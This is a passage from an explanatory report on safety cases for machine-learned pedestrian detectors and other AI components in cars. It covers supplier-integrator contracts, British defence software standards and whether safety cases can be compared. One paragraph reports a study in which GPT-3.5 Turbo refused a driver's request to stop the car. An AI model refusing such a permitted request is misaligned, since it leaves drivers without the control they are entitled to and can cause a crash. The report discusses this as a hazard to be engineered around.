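Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a comparison between industries cannot separate the effect of the safety case from the danger of the work. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply to Leveson on the same mailing list, reports no systematic bias among the assessors its author knows, and says that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. This is one engineer's experience, but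 it suggests that the form of the document alone is less likely to decide how people think.

The usual remedies are independent review and a deliberate search for evidence against the claim. Both are sensible, but there is little proof of how well either works. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers marked 15 and 18 fallacies in the first airspace case and 29 between them. The second reader added a lot, but part of the gain arose because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring error and the other marked it every time. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, but the fatal risk remained open.

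The evidence that searching for objections helps is even weaker. One technique in Graydon and Holloway's survey asks reviewers to rate how insufficient each piece of evidence is, as well as how sufficient, to counter confirmation bias. Its developers reported from "preliminary experience" that this helped, but they had run no experiment. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case entirely free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept the criticism as credible in *Safety Cases* and say that whether safety cases work at all is largely untested.

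Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial that could begin to fill this gap. Students and engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set of safety arguments, and the researchers would compare the scores of readers with and without the catalogue. A carmaker could test its own reviewers in a similar way by deliberately leaving gaps in a detector's safety case, such as a missing set of night images, and counting how many the reviewers find.

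## Dividing the safety argument between supplier and integrator

Reviewers can check every claim in a supplier's safety case and still miss a gap between that case and the carmaker's. The supplier of a pedestrian detector does not know how hard the car brakes or which countries it will be sold in, and the carmaker rarely knows what the training images showed. Each company can argue only about its own part and must make assumptions about the other's.

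### Agreements and elements out of context

Companies that work together from the start can settle many of these matters in the development interface agreement that ISO 26262 requires. They divide up the safety work and name a safety manager on each side, and the customer passes on target values, such as a limit on failures. Unlike an agreement about ordinary software, one about a learned detector also has to state who decides what the test images must show, who may look at them, and how soon the supplier must announce that it has retrained the model.

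Many suppliers develop a component before they have a customer. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier imagines a car, writes down the safety requirements a carmaker would probably set for the component, and develops the component to meet them. A carmaker that buys the component has to compare the imagined car with its own. Where they differ, the carmaker can change the car, ask the supplier to change the component, or show that the difference is harmless.

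*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why this is difficult even for an electric motor. One of the researchers advised on a vehicle with flat motors that could be arranged in several ways, such as one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The same fault has different effects in each layout, because a motor that fails at a single wheel can pull the car to one side, while one on the axle affects both wheels. McDermid and colleagues found dealing with this variety more complex than analysing an actual design.

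### Modules and contracts

Engineers can also split the safety case into modules, one for each company or component. In Goal Structuring Notation, an author can cite a claim that another module supports. The carmaker's diagram might contain the claim that the detector misses pedestrians in at most 5% of frames, with a pointer to supplier A's module instead of A's evidence. When A retrains the detector, the carmaker needs to re-examine only the claims that one module cites from the other. But the conditions attached to a claim stay in A's module, so the carmaker's engineers may overlook them.

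A contract puts the conditions next to the claim, in the form "if the integrator guarantees X, the component guarantees Y". Suppose that supplier A has limited its claims to daylight and offers this contract:

- X: the camera sits between 1.35 and 1.45 metres above the road, and the light is at least 1,000 lux, roughly that of an overcast day.
- Y: the detector misses pedestrians in at most 5% of frames within 50 metres, and its estimates of their distance are at most 5% off.

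The argument for the whole car then needs three claims:

1. If X holds, then Y holds.
2. If Y holds, the car brakes in time.
3. X holds in this car, wherever it uses the detector.

Supplier A can support claim 1, and the carmaker can support claim 2 with braking simulations. Claim 3 depends on facts about the finished car and its markets. The argument still works if the carmaker guarantees more than A needs, for example by keeping the camera between 1.38 and 1.42 metres.

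### Two valid arguments and an unsafe car

In this invented case, the carmaker fits A's detector to a low sports model, with the camera 1.1 metres above the road. The detector estimates a pedestrian's distance from the point where the feet touch the ground. On a flat road,

distance = camera height × focal length ÷ pixels below the horizon,

with the focal length measured in pixels. The software uses a height of 1.4 metres, so its estimates are 1.4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.27 times too long.

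The carmaker's program brakes when the estimated distance to a pedestrian is 25 metres. At 60 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 3.3 + 19.8 ≈ 23.2 metres to stop. With the camera at the right height, the car stops in time even if the estimate is 5% off. With the lower camera, the estimate is 25 metres when the pedestrian is only 19.6 metres away, and the car hits them at about 25 km/h.

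The carmaker also sells the model in northern Norway. In Tromsø, the sun stays below the horizon from late November to mid-January, and daylight peaks at some tens of lux. The carmaker uses radar to brake for pedestrians after dark, but its software treats anything above 10 lux as day. At noon in December, the car therefore relies on the camera instead, at light levels that A's evidence does not cover.

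A's argument is still valid, because it covers only cameras at the stated height in the stated light. The carmaker's argument is also valid, because the car brakes in time whenever the detector performs as promised. Separate assessors could approve both, but Claim 3 is false, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking it. The body designers chose the camera's height and the sales department chose the countries, possibly long after the safety engineers had finished.

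The wrong height would distort every distance by the same ratio, so engineers would probably notice it on the first day of track tests, but the lighting problem might not appear until the first winter. A could reduce both risks by building its conditions into the product, so that the detector does not start if calibration gives a height outside the range and warns the car when the light is too low.

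### Why the list of assumptions is never complete

Some components need only a short list of assumptions. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the British guidance on complying with Defence Standard 00-56, gives the example of a ready-made winch. Its supplier can summarise the hazards (trapped hands), the ways it fails (locking or sticking) and the load limit. An integrator who installs it on a lifeboat can use this summary to work out whether the winch needs a guard.

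Supplier A could list camera height and light because somebody thought of them, but the detector may also depend on conditions nobody considered, such as how the camera's chip processes colour, how strongly it compresses the image, or whether a strip of bonnet shows at the bottom. If the same strip of bonnet appeared in every training image, training did nothing to make the detector work without it. A needs to assume that the carmaker's images resemble those in A's test, but nobody can define "resemble" in a way the carmaker could check, just as nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels.

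Conditions can also combine. Twenty conditions with three levels each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. The contract covers all of them, but a test can include only a tiny fraction.

McDermid and colleagues show what it takes to make a vague assumption specific by asking whether a self-driving car that works in France would be safe in Germany. An engineer has to find out whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since a smaller sign is harder to detect from far away. Engineers can check this because governments publish their sign designs, but there is no similar catalogue for pedestrians' winter coats.

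The carmaker's best protection is to record images with the camera in its own car, label them and run the detector on them. This tests all the unwritten assumptions at once, though only for the conditions in the recordings. The carmaker would have to repeat the test if the camera's maker changed the image processing, even if A had not changed the model.

### What integrators need from their suppliers

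British defence projects face the same division of work on a larger scale, because a single platform, such as a ship or an aircraft, can contain software from many companies, some of it written earlier for other customers. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012), which BAE Systems funded, gives four reasons why integrators often have to do expensive extra work before they can make a safety case for the whole platform:

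- Suppliers differ about what counts as an acceptable approach to software safety.
- They provide too little evidence.
- They do not understand how their software could contribute to the platform's hazards.
- They claim to have developed safe software without sufficiently demonstrating or justifying it.

Hawkins and Kelly wanted to tell suppliers clearly what they must show without dictating how. The integrator must first tell each supplier, early on, which hazards its software could contribute to and how critical each contribution is. For example, Supplier A would learn that the car may not brake if the software misses a pedestrian, and that a false detection can cause a rear-end collision. The supplier must then address five principles for all software that may contribute to a hazard. The examples in the table come from *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly,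 2013).

| Principle | What the supplier must demonstrate | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The safety requirements address the software's contributions to hazards | Infusion pumps read one keystroke as several, so 10 mL an hour could become 100 |
| Satisfaction | The software meets those requirements | Engineers tested the Mars Polar Lander's software inadequately, and its engines probably shut down too early |
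| Decomposition | Detailed requirements keep the intent of the general ones | An Airbus failed to slow down in time at Warsaw in 1993 |
| Hazardous behaviour | The supplier has looked for dangerous behaviour and dealt with it | A Boeing 777's software went back to using a sensor that had failed four years earlier |
| Absence of errors | Development has not introduced dangerous errors | An imprecise number conversion contributed to a Patriot battery's failure to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers |

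The principles are the same for all software, but the confidence a supplier must provide depends on how critical its contribution is. Integrators judge this from how severe the hazard is, how much control the software has, and whether other equipment could compensate for a failure. The table shows what the four levels mean for the satisfaction principle and how independent the people who check the evidence must be.

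| Criticality | Remaining uncertainty about whether the software meets its safety requirements | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | None ("absolute assurance") | Separate organisation |
| High | Some, but unlikely to lead to a violation, after all reasonably practicable steps | Separate department |
| Medium | Could lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances | Separate department |
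| Low | Could lead to a violation, but not in normal operation | Separate person |

If the people who assessed the two detectors in the earlier example had also checked the test evidence, B's outside firm would meet the independence criterion at every level, and A's safety department would meet it at every level except Critical.

Hawkins and Kelly also list the weaknesses of each type of evidence, and most of them apply directly to a detector:

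- Tests may not cover enough cases, as with A's daytime frames.
- Mathematical analysis depends on the accuracy of its assumptions about the software and hardware. A proof about a network may not hold for the compressed version in the car.
- Reviews are subjective and can reveal errors only in what the developers documented. Nobody has documented the meaning of a network's parameters.
- Experience in the field may not have exposed every error, and the new environment may differ from the old one.
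- Hazard analysis is subjective to varying degrees and may overlook some kinds of failure.

A supplier may therefore need several types of evidence for one principle. If it has already followed another standard, such as IEC 61508, it can use that work, but has to show how the work addresses each principle and fill any gaps.

### Applying the framework to a learned detector

The validity principle still applies unchanged, because whether the carmaker has set the right limit on missed pedestrians does not depend on how the supplier built the detector. However, Hawkins and Kelly give no criteria by level for this principle, so an integrator has little guidance for judging how well a supplier has justified a figure such as 5%.

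The satisfaction principle also carries over if the requirement is a rate that a test can estimate. The principle on hazardous behaviour applies too, but suppliers must look for dangerous kinds of image as well as dangerous design decisions, and they cannot list them all. The framework allows for this below the Critical level.

Decomposition is harder, as the Warsaw accident shows. The general requirement, that the aircraft must not use its spoilers and thrust reversers until it is on the ground, was sound. The developers translated "on the ground" into measurable conditions. The spoilers would work only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition held. The aircraft touched down tilted to one side on a very wet runway, so only one landing gear carried weight and its wheel skidded without reaching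 the required speed. Neither condition held, and although the software worked exactly as specified, the aircraft ran off the runway and two of the 70 people on board died.

Engineers can in principle check such a translation one step at a time, but for a learned detector they can check only the first few steps. The carmaker's requirement to "detect pedestrians" becomes a miss rate, a score and a description of the data, and training then produces the detector. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from the British regulator, likewise identifies significant differences between AI and ordinary software, especially in low-level requirements and their verification. It recommends that developers explain carefully how hazard analysis, performance and data requirements, the learning method and the tests together preserve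 the intent of the original requirement.

A supplier can meaningfully claim that the ordinary code around the network has no errors. Suppliers can also look for mistakes in the data, such as wrong labels. But no one can go through the network's millions of parameters and declare them free of errors.

The Critical level allows no uncertainty, which a learned detector cannot achieve. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the requirement is taken literally, ordinary software cannot meet it either, because every type of evidence on the list has weaknesses. But for a simple program with a proof, the remaining doubt is about things such as the compiler and the chip, while for a detector it is about whether the component does its main job.

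The practical solution is to make the component less critical. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Engineers judged that the two would fail independently, so they needed less confidence in the software. For AI, the Military Aviation Authority similarly recommends reducing the criticality of the AI part, for instance with conventional safety monitors, and using models that stay fixed after training.

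A carmaker could back up A's camera with radar and rate the detector High instead of Critical, but only if the camera and radar rarely fail together. A dark coat that hides a person from the camera makes little difference to the radar, but a parked van can hide the person from both. At the High level, A would still have to take "all reasonably practicable steps", and the companies could disagree about whether that includes another winter of recording in Norway.

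### The return of Defence Standard 00-55

Hawkins and Kelly wrote their framework for the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56. Britain previously had a separate standard for military software, 00-55, first published in interim form in 1991. Its second version, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), relied heavily on formal specification and proof. In January 2005 the ministry released a goal-based issue of 00-56. Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that this issue moved away from mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf products. 00-55 fell out of use.

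The ministry brought back 00-55 within a decade. Software was often blamed for failures in large projects, and the ministry responded by "resurrecting" the standard, according to a seminar announcement by Parsons (2014), *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3*. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement organisation, reports that 00-56 remained goal-based and the new 00-55 set five objectives for software. These objectives closely match the principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly published in 2013, which treat development errors as one kind of hazardous behaviour and add a principle on confidence.

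Suppliers meet the objectives through existing civil standards, such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C. Where a civil standard does not cover a military requirement, the supplier must identify and fill the gap. In its 2023 guidance, the ministry names artificial intelligence as a possible gap. The standard that sets the objectives now has a sixth, on the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour. A detector whose parameters stay fixed after training may not count as adaptive, so the other five objectives matter more for it.

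The revived standard gives more weight to process than the framework did. The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, calls a rigorous development process the only viable way to deal with hazards from software bugs. It also reports that the two requirements people most often overlook before signing a contract are agreeing on a civil standard and on how much safety evidence the supplier will provide. Without the second agreement, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. In 2012, Hawkins and Kelly listed too little evidence as one cause of extra work.

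### Evidence that suppliers will not show

Suppliers may refuse to share evidence because it contains trade secrets. Good training data can be a supplier's main competitive advantage, and a rival could learn a product's weaknesses from a detailed test report. In its 2023 guidance, the ministry suggests that bidders who cannot disclose required information, for example because of intellectual property or arms export rules, explain in their bid how they will deal with this. A carmaker could ask the same of its bidders, since it has much more leverage before it chooses a supplier than afterwards.

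The carmaker does not need all of the data. Knowing what the test images showed matters much more than knowing what the training images showed, because a sound test reveals the effects of poor training data. A supplier can provide counts of frames by weather, light and distance without releasing any images, although the carmaker has to trust the labels behind the counts. An assessor could inspect the images under a confidentiality agreement, but the carmaker would receive only the assessor's judgement. The carmaker could also test the detector on its own images, but would have to keep them secret so that the supplier could not train on them.

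The problem grows further down the supply chain. Supplier A may have hired one company to label its images and bought the initial network from another, and the carmaker has no contract with either. The UN rules on automated driving require carmakers to manage safety requirements through the supply chain. In a summary on Mondaq, the law firm Bennett Jones includes suppliers, software developers and service providers among the companies affected by the rules.

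The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American car industry, objected to this part of the draft in comments to NHTSA, although it supported adopting the rules as a whole. It argued that carmakers often have limited information about their suppliers' suppliers, that some of these companies are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and that the required documents may conflict with contracts and intellectual property rights. It asked for requirements proportionate to the risk, confidentiality agreements for everyone with access to the documents, and assessments that are not influenced by information about a competitor's system.

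The request for proportion is reasonable, since a company that makes door handles need not explain its data. Limited visibility is a weaker argument against the duty. If a carmaker cannot find out who labelled the test images and how, it cannot support a claim in its safety case, whether or not a regulator asks about it. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, was more positive. Its *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) predicts a significant effect on the supply chain and lists safety evidence among the products for which the rules offer a clearer path. The chance to sell this evidence gives suppliers a reason to produce it.

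### Models that come without safety evidence

General-purpose models are an extreme case, because their makers did not develop them for cars and may not have a contract with the carmaker beyond the terms of use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that turn a driver's spoken request into an action by the car. Carmakers have no control over such a model's data or training and little access to its technical details, so they cannot produce the evidence on data and training that a method like AMLAS requires.

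Researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and a language model chooses a script that controls the car. They gave four models the same 30 requests.

| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
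| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17 s | 105 s |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds. The models' choices agreed with a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but this agreement does not measure correctness. When the driver asked the car to speed up, the rule and all four models selected a lane change to the left.

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused one request, which was to stop the car. Developers train general-purpose models to decline certain requests, and a refusal that would be harmless in a chat window is a hazard on the road. Feakins and colleagues do not claim to know how often such refusals happen, because 30 requests are too few to tell. The times in the table will be out of date, since newer models have appeared. In the accompanying safety argument, the researchers left the claim about a safety monitor incomplete because it was unclear how such a monitor would work.

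McDermid and colleagues trace the difficulty to two different ideas of safety. Model makers mostly evaluate what a model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, while safety engineers start from a hazard in a particular use. McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case, with one module for the general-purpose model and another for its specific purpose. The maker's tests would supply evidence for the first module, and carmakers could also use them to identify what kinds of failure to look for. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that connecting the two modules needs more research. Their proposal also doesn't oblige the model's maker to provide the evidence for its module.

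Detector suppliers have a milder version of this problem if they start from a network that another company trained. A supplier can test the finished detector, but it cannot show that its test images had no influence on training unless it knows which images the other company used. It could avoid this difficulty by recording its test images after the other company has finished training.

If the carmaker uses two detectors as a safeguard, it also risks both failing together. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. Suppose A's and B's detectors each overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both overlook the same person once in a million encounters. If both companies started from the same network and a tenth of each detector's failures come from a weakness in it, both fail together about once in 10,000 encounters,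 which is 100 times as often. The carmaker cannot discover this shared weakness from two separate safety cases if neither supplier names the network it started from, so it should ask for the name even when it cannot get the training data.

When the maker of a model provides no evidence, the integrator can still limit what depends on the model. In the experiment by Feakins and colleagues, the keyword rule correctly selected stopping the car when GPT-3.5 Turbo refused. A carmaker could use such a rule, which it can check with ordinary methods, to handle stopping, and use the language model only for requests where a late or wrong answer does no harm.

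## Whether safety cases from different suppliers can be compared

A carmaker with safety evidence from two suppliers still has to choose between their products. This would be easier if the two safety cases were comparable, meaning that a reader could rank them or treat them as equal. But people use "comparable" for at least five kinds of similarity.

| Kind of likeness | What the two cases have in common | What can still differ |
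|---|---|---|
| Same form | Notation, headings and layout of the argument | What the claims mean |
| Same claims | Limits, definitions and conditions | How well the evidence supports the claims |
| Same strength of evidence | How much confidence the evidence justifies | How often each detector fails |
| Same remaining risk | The danger left over in the same car on the same roads | What assessors conclude |
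| Same verdict | The decision that different assessors reach | Whether the decision is right |

Two suppliers could fill in the same GSN diagram and still make different claims. Both might write that their detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians, but if supplier A counts only fully visible people and supplier B also counts people half hidden behind parked cars, B's claim is much harder to meet.

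If the suppliers agree on a definition, their claims match, but their evidence can differ in strength. Supplier A might test its detector on 20,000 people and supplier B on 400. The risks can also differ when the evidence is equally strong. Two tests of the same size and quality might both establish that a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians, when one detector misses 0.8% and the other 0.1%.

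Two detectors can be equally dangerous in the same car and still receive opposite verdicts, because assessors can disagree or suppliers can test under different conditions.

### One detector, two test results

Suppose suppliers A and B both license the same detector from a third company and test it separately. The detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 4% by night. The two tests contain different shares of night images, and the carmaker expects 30% of its cars' encounters with pedestrians to happen at night.

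| | Pedestrians at night | Calculation | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% | 0.85% |
| B's test | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 4% | 2.25% |
| The carmaker's cars | 30% | 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 4% | 1.55% |

If the carmaker allows a miss rate of at most 1%, A passes and B fails. The carmaker therefore buys from A, and its cars miss 1.55% of pedestrians, the same percentage they would have missed with B's product.

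The suppliers' argument trees could be identical. Each might have a top claim about missed pedestrians on city streets by day and night, a supporting test report, and confidence arguments about the labels and the separation of test data from training data. The mix of day and night images would appear only in the test reports. For this detector, any test in which fewer than one pedestrian in seven appears at night gives a miss rate below 1%, and a supplier can truthfully report that rate.

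The mix can also reverse a ranking. If B improved its detector to miss only 0.4% by day and 3% by night, it would report 1.7% on its own test, twice A's figure, even though its detector would be better than A's in both conditions.

The suppliers can remedy this by reporting day and night results separately, so that the carmaker can apply its own mix. The two estimates then agree, but the evidence behind them is still unequal. If each test contained 10,000 pedestrians, A's included only 1,000 at night and B's included 5,000. The estimate of 1.55% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points with A's data and 0.2 with B's.

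Two categories may also be too few. The night figure of 4% could come from a miss rate of 2% on lit streets and 10% on unlit ones, if three quarters of the pedestrians at night were on lit streets. A car that met half of its night-time pedestrians on unlit streets would then miss 6% overall. The supplier would have to divide the results further, which would leave fewer pedestrians in each category.

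### The argument for a shared structure

Proposals for a common structure usually depend on four premises, although their supporters seldom list them:

1. A safety case makes a supplier's claims explicit.
2. Readers can match the explicit claims of one supplier with those of another.
3. Readers can put the evidence for matching claims on one scale.
4. Assessors apply the same threshold on that scale.

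If all four hold, suppliers who use the same structure will receive consistent verdicts. The premises become harder to defend further down the list.

Safety cases make claims more explicit than test reports do, but less explicit than their supporters hope. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* describes industrial cases in which the diagram divides a claim into smaller ones but the author never explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. The top claim of one early case amounted to "we followed an accepted process". *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores automatic review with language models, points out that authors may assume a reviewer knows the system as well as its developers do. Reviewers then have to find the argument in documents that can run to hundreds of pages.

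Matching claims mostly requires agreeing on definitions. If supplier A limits the share of frames in which its detector misses a person, and supplier B limits the share of people its detector never finds, nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how the misses cluster. The suppliers are unlikely to agree on a definition on their own, since each has already collected its data. The carmaker can solve much of this problem by writing the claim itself and asking both suppliers to support it.

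Miss rates from the same test can be compared on a single scale, but most of the evidence that makes those rates believable cannot. Suppose supplier A has more night images and supplier B has better labels. If A were ahead on both, the carmaker could rank the suppliers without any scale, but here it has to decide how many extra images make up for a worse label check. Methods for calculating confidence are supposed to answer such questions. Bloomfield and Rushby offer one that gives a probability for the top claim, but Graydon and Holloway's objection about counting hazards implies that a supplier may be able to raise this probability by dividing its claims differently.

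Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and only two had used one on a real system. Ten mentioned that the results are hard to interpret, for example whether a confidence of 0.82 is enough to release a product, or whether 0.87 would be. One participant worried about comparison: "it could be that I put some numbers, and you put totally different numbers".

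The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, and most had never tried the methods they criticised, so the study is better evidence of which methods practitioners accept than of which methods work. Acceptance still matters, because a buyer cannot compare two suppliers' safety cases on a scale that only one of them uses.

### The objection to one-off cases

The premise that assessors apply the same threshold has attracted the strongest criticism. In their 2010 talk *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues argued that regulators would be unable to cope with hundreds of one-off safety cases. If every company chooses its own kinds of evidence and argument, an assessor never sees enough similar cases to learn what a good one looks like. They concluded that nobody had a repeatable, objective way to assess safety cases.

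They wanted software engineers to work more like civil engineers, whose codes prescribe both the product and the method of analysis. A Canadian standard for concrete buildings, for example, requires the concrete in certain thin structures to reach a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can test a sample, and another inspector with the same equipment should get nearly the same result.

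This comparison is less helpful for a pedestrian detector. The concrete code rests on a tested theory of how buildings carry loads, but no comparable theory connects a network's properties to its behaviour on the road. By the group's distinction, the codes cover normal designs, while a learned detector is a radical design, which uses technology that engineers do not yet have established methods for. A committee writing a detector code now would have to choose its numbers with little evidence.

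Their point about experience still holds despite this reply. An assessor who has seen thirty pedestrian detectors tested in the same way can recognise an unusually small night sample at once. Suppliers would also benefit because they could better predict what an assessor will accept. Predictability was one of the criteria in the 2013 York comparison of the two approaches. To gain this kind of experience, assessors need similar cases but not necessarily a fixed list of methods.

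### How far assessors agree

Very few studies measure whether different assessors reach the same conclusion about the same safety case. The closest substitute is research on ratings of software development processes. SPICE was a project to develop an international standard for such ratings. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, uses an assessment at a British aircraft company in 1996. One assessor from inside the company and one from outside attended the same interviews, then separately graded each practice on a four-point scale from "not adequate" to "fully adequate".

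The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For example, suppose two assessors grade 20 practices and agree on 16, or 80%. If each gives the top grade to 80% of the practices and the next grade to the rest, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 80%.

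The assessors' agreement fell short of the researchers' minimum benchmark on six of the 15 processes they rated. On three of those six, one assessor's ratings were systematically biased relative to the other's. The assessors were experienced, and the internal ones had just completed five days of training. El Emam and colleagues note that low agreement would undermine the use of such ratings in awarding contracts, which is what a carmaker would want them for.

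The study covers a single assessment under the first version of SPICE, so the exact proportion means little for today's ratings. Assessors would probably disagree more about safety cases, because they have to judge whole arguments without a common list of practices to grade.

Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found few of the same faults, and the expert estimates that Graydon describes varied widely. Both findings are consistent with that guess. But neither exercise required a verdict, and two reviewers who notice different faults might both reject the case.

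Diemert and colleagues add that nine of their 19 interviewees named subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence, but this does not measure how much assessors disagree. Researchers have trouble measuring that disagreement because companies seldom publish complete safety cases.

A regulator could run the missing study with the procedure that El Emam and colleagues recommend. The regulator would split an assessment team into two groups of similar training and experience, give both the same documents and interviews, and keep the groups from discussing their judgements with each other until both had finished. Each case in the sample would need one additional assessment.

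### Patterns and templates

Argument patterns, such as those that accompany the six stages of AMLAS, are the usual way to give safety cases the same form. One pattern in Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* starts with the claim that some named software is acceptably safe to operate within a named system, then adds a claim for each hazard the software may contribute to. The core argument is the same for every system, but the support for it may differ.

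Patterns can also be too uniform. Hawkins and Kelly criticise an earlier catalogue because its rigid structure left little room for other strategies, which novel technologies might need.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) faced the same choice when they wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, on a contract for the British defence laboratory Dstl. A template can settle the reasoning in advance and leave the user to fill in names, or it can supply the routine parts and leave the reasoning to the user. They chose something nearer to the second kind and described their templates as scaffolding, with discussion of the issues at each point. This should lead to better reasoning about an unfamiliar technology, but two users may produce quite different cases.

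*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the upper part of the argument. Engineers from a German university, the truck maker MAN and the assessment company TÜV SÜD derived ten structural requirements for an automated vehicle's safety argument. Their structure has separate branches for the product, the development process, compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the argument. The context branch is meant to give outside assessors the background that a company's own engineers take for granted. Assessors would know where to look in every safety case that followed this structure, but the structure does not set an acceptable miss rate.

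*New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes a stronger kind of template that covers the complete safety case for a family of products, such as infusion pumps. For each item of evidence, the template describes what the developer must supply and gives acceptance criteria. A developer who cannot obtain the specified evidence may substitute something else but must record the change, as with a deviation from a standard.

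A template of this kind for pedestrian detectors could secure the same claims as well as the same form, and part of the same strength of evidence. It would have to specify at least:

- who counts as a pedestrian, including how much of the body must be visible
- whether a miss means one frame or a whole encounter
- separate results for daylight, lit streets and unlit streets
- the smallest number of different people in each condition
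- how a second team checks the labels
- the version of the detector that the supplier tested

With such a template, A and B would both have reported about 0.5% by day and 4% by night, and the carmaker could have calculated the 1.55% itself. The suppliers could still train their detectors differently. The template would have to be written by someone with enough authority to make competing suppliers use it.

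Little is known about how well assurance case patterns work across companies. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found 92 studies from two decades, with new patterns appearing for learned systems. *Assurance case patterns on-line catalogue* (Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz) offers 45 patterns and describes how one medical device case was restructured with them. But *Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues) reports very little reuse, especially between organisations, and attributes this mainly to how few people publish their experiences. Companies may therefore be reusing patterns privately, in which case a company's safety cases may resemble each other but not those of its competitors.

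### Parity of assurance in air traffic software

The British air traffic rules SW01 were meant to secure equal assurance from suppliers that had followed different standards, a more ambitious aim than a common form. Penny and colleagues explain that the regulator would define the limits of an acceptable argument and its evidence for each goal. Suppliers that had followed either IEC 61508 or the aviation standard would have to argue that their evidence stayed within those limits.

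SW01 divides software safety into four claims. The safety requirements must be right, the software must satisfy them, developers must be able to trace each requirement through the design into the finished program, and all the evidence must come from the version the supplier delivers. The last claim would be false if a supplier delivered a detector that it had retrained after the test.

Each safety requirement receives an assurance evidence level from 1 to 5, with higher levels requiring a more rigorous argument and more evidence. Penny and colleagues warn against confusing these levels with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, which help developers choose good practices. An assurance evidence level indicates what the regulator needs to see before approving the system.

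SW01 also separates direct evidence about a claim from backing evidence that the direct evidence is credible. In A's case, the test result would be direct evidence and the label check backing evidence. At the higher levels, the regulator expects a second, independent argument with its own direct and backing evidence. A supplier might base one argument on tests and the other on records from cars already in service, so that a mistake in the test images would not undermine both.

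Choosing the level was the difficult part. The level depends mainly on how critical the function is, but Penny and colleagues thought it should also reflect how complex the requirements are, how novel the solution is, and how the project is organised. A project under stress with inexperienced contractors and a long chain of contracts would deserve more scrutiny than a small system similar to one already in use. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs but found no procedure suitable for a regulation. The service provider therefore proposes the level, and the regulator accepts or rejects it.

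The later framework for defence software by Hawkins and Kelly, which grades suppliers' contributions to hazards, depends on judgement in the same way. In British air traffic control, though, a single regulator accepted the levels and could compare providers' proposals. Two detector suppliers who each hire an assessor have no common judge unless the carmaker takes on that role.

Penny and colleagues wrote when SW01 was still a draft, so they describe how parity was supposed to work, not whether the regulator achieved it. Full parity would have meant only that the evidence was equally strong, so two programs could meet the same level with equally good arguments and still fail at different rates.

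### Common tests and data from the road

The most direct way to compare the remaining risk is to run both detectors on the same images. The carmaker could do this, or an authority could do it for everyone. In the day-and-night example, the two copies of the detector would get the same result, whatever the mix of day and night images.

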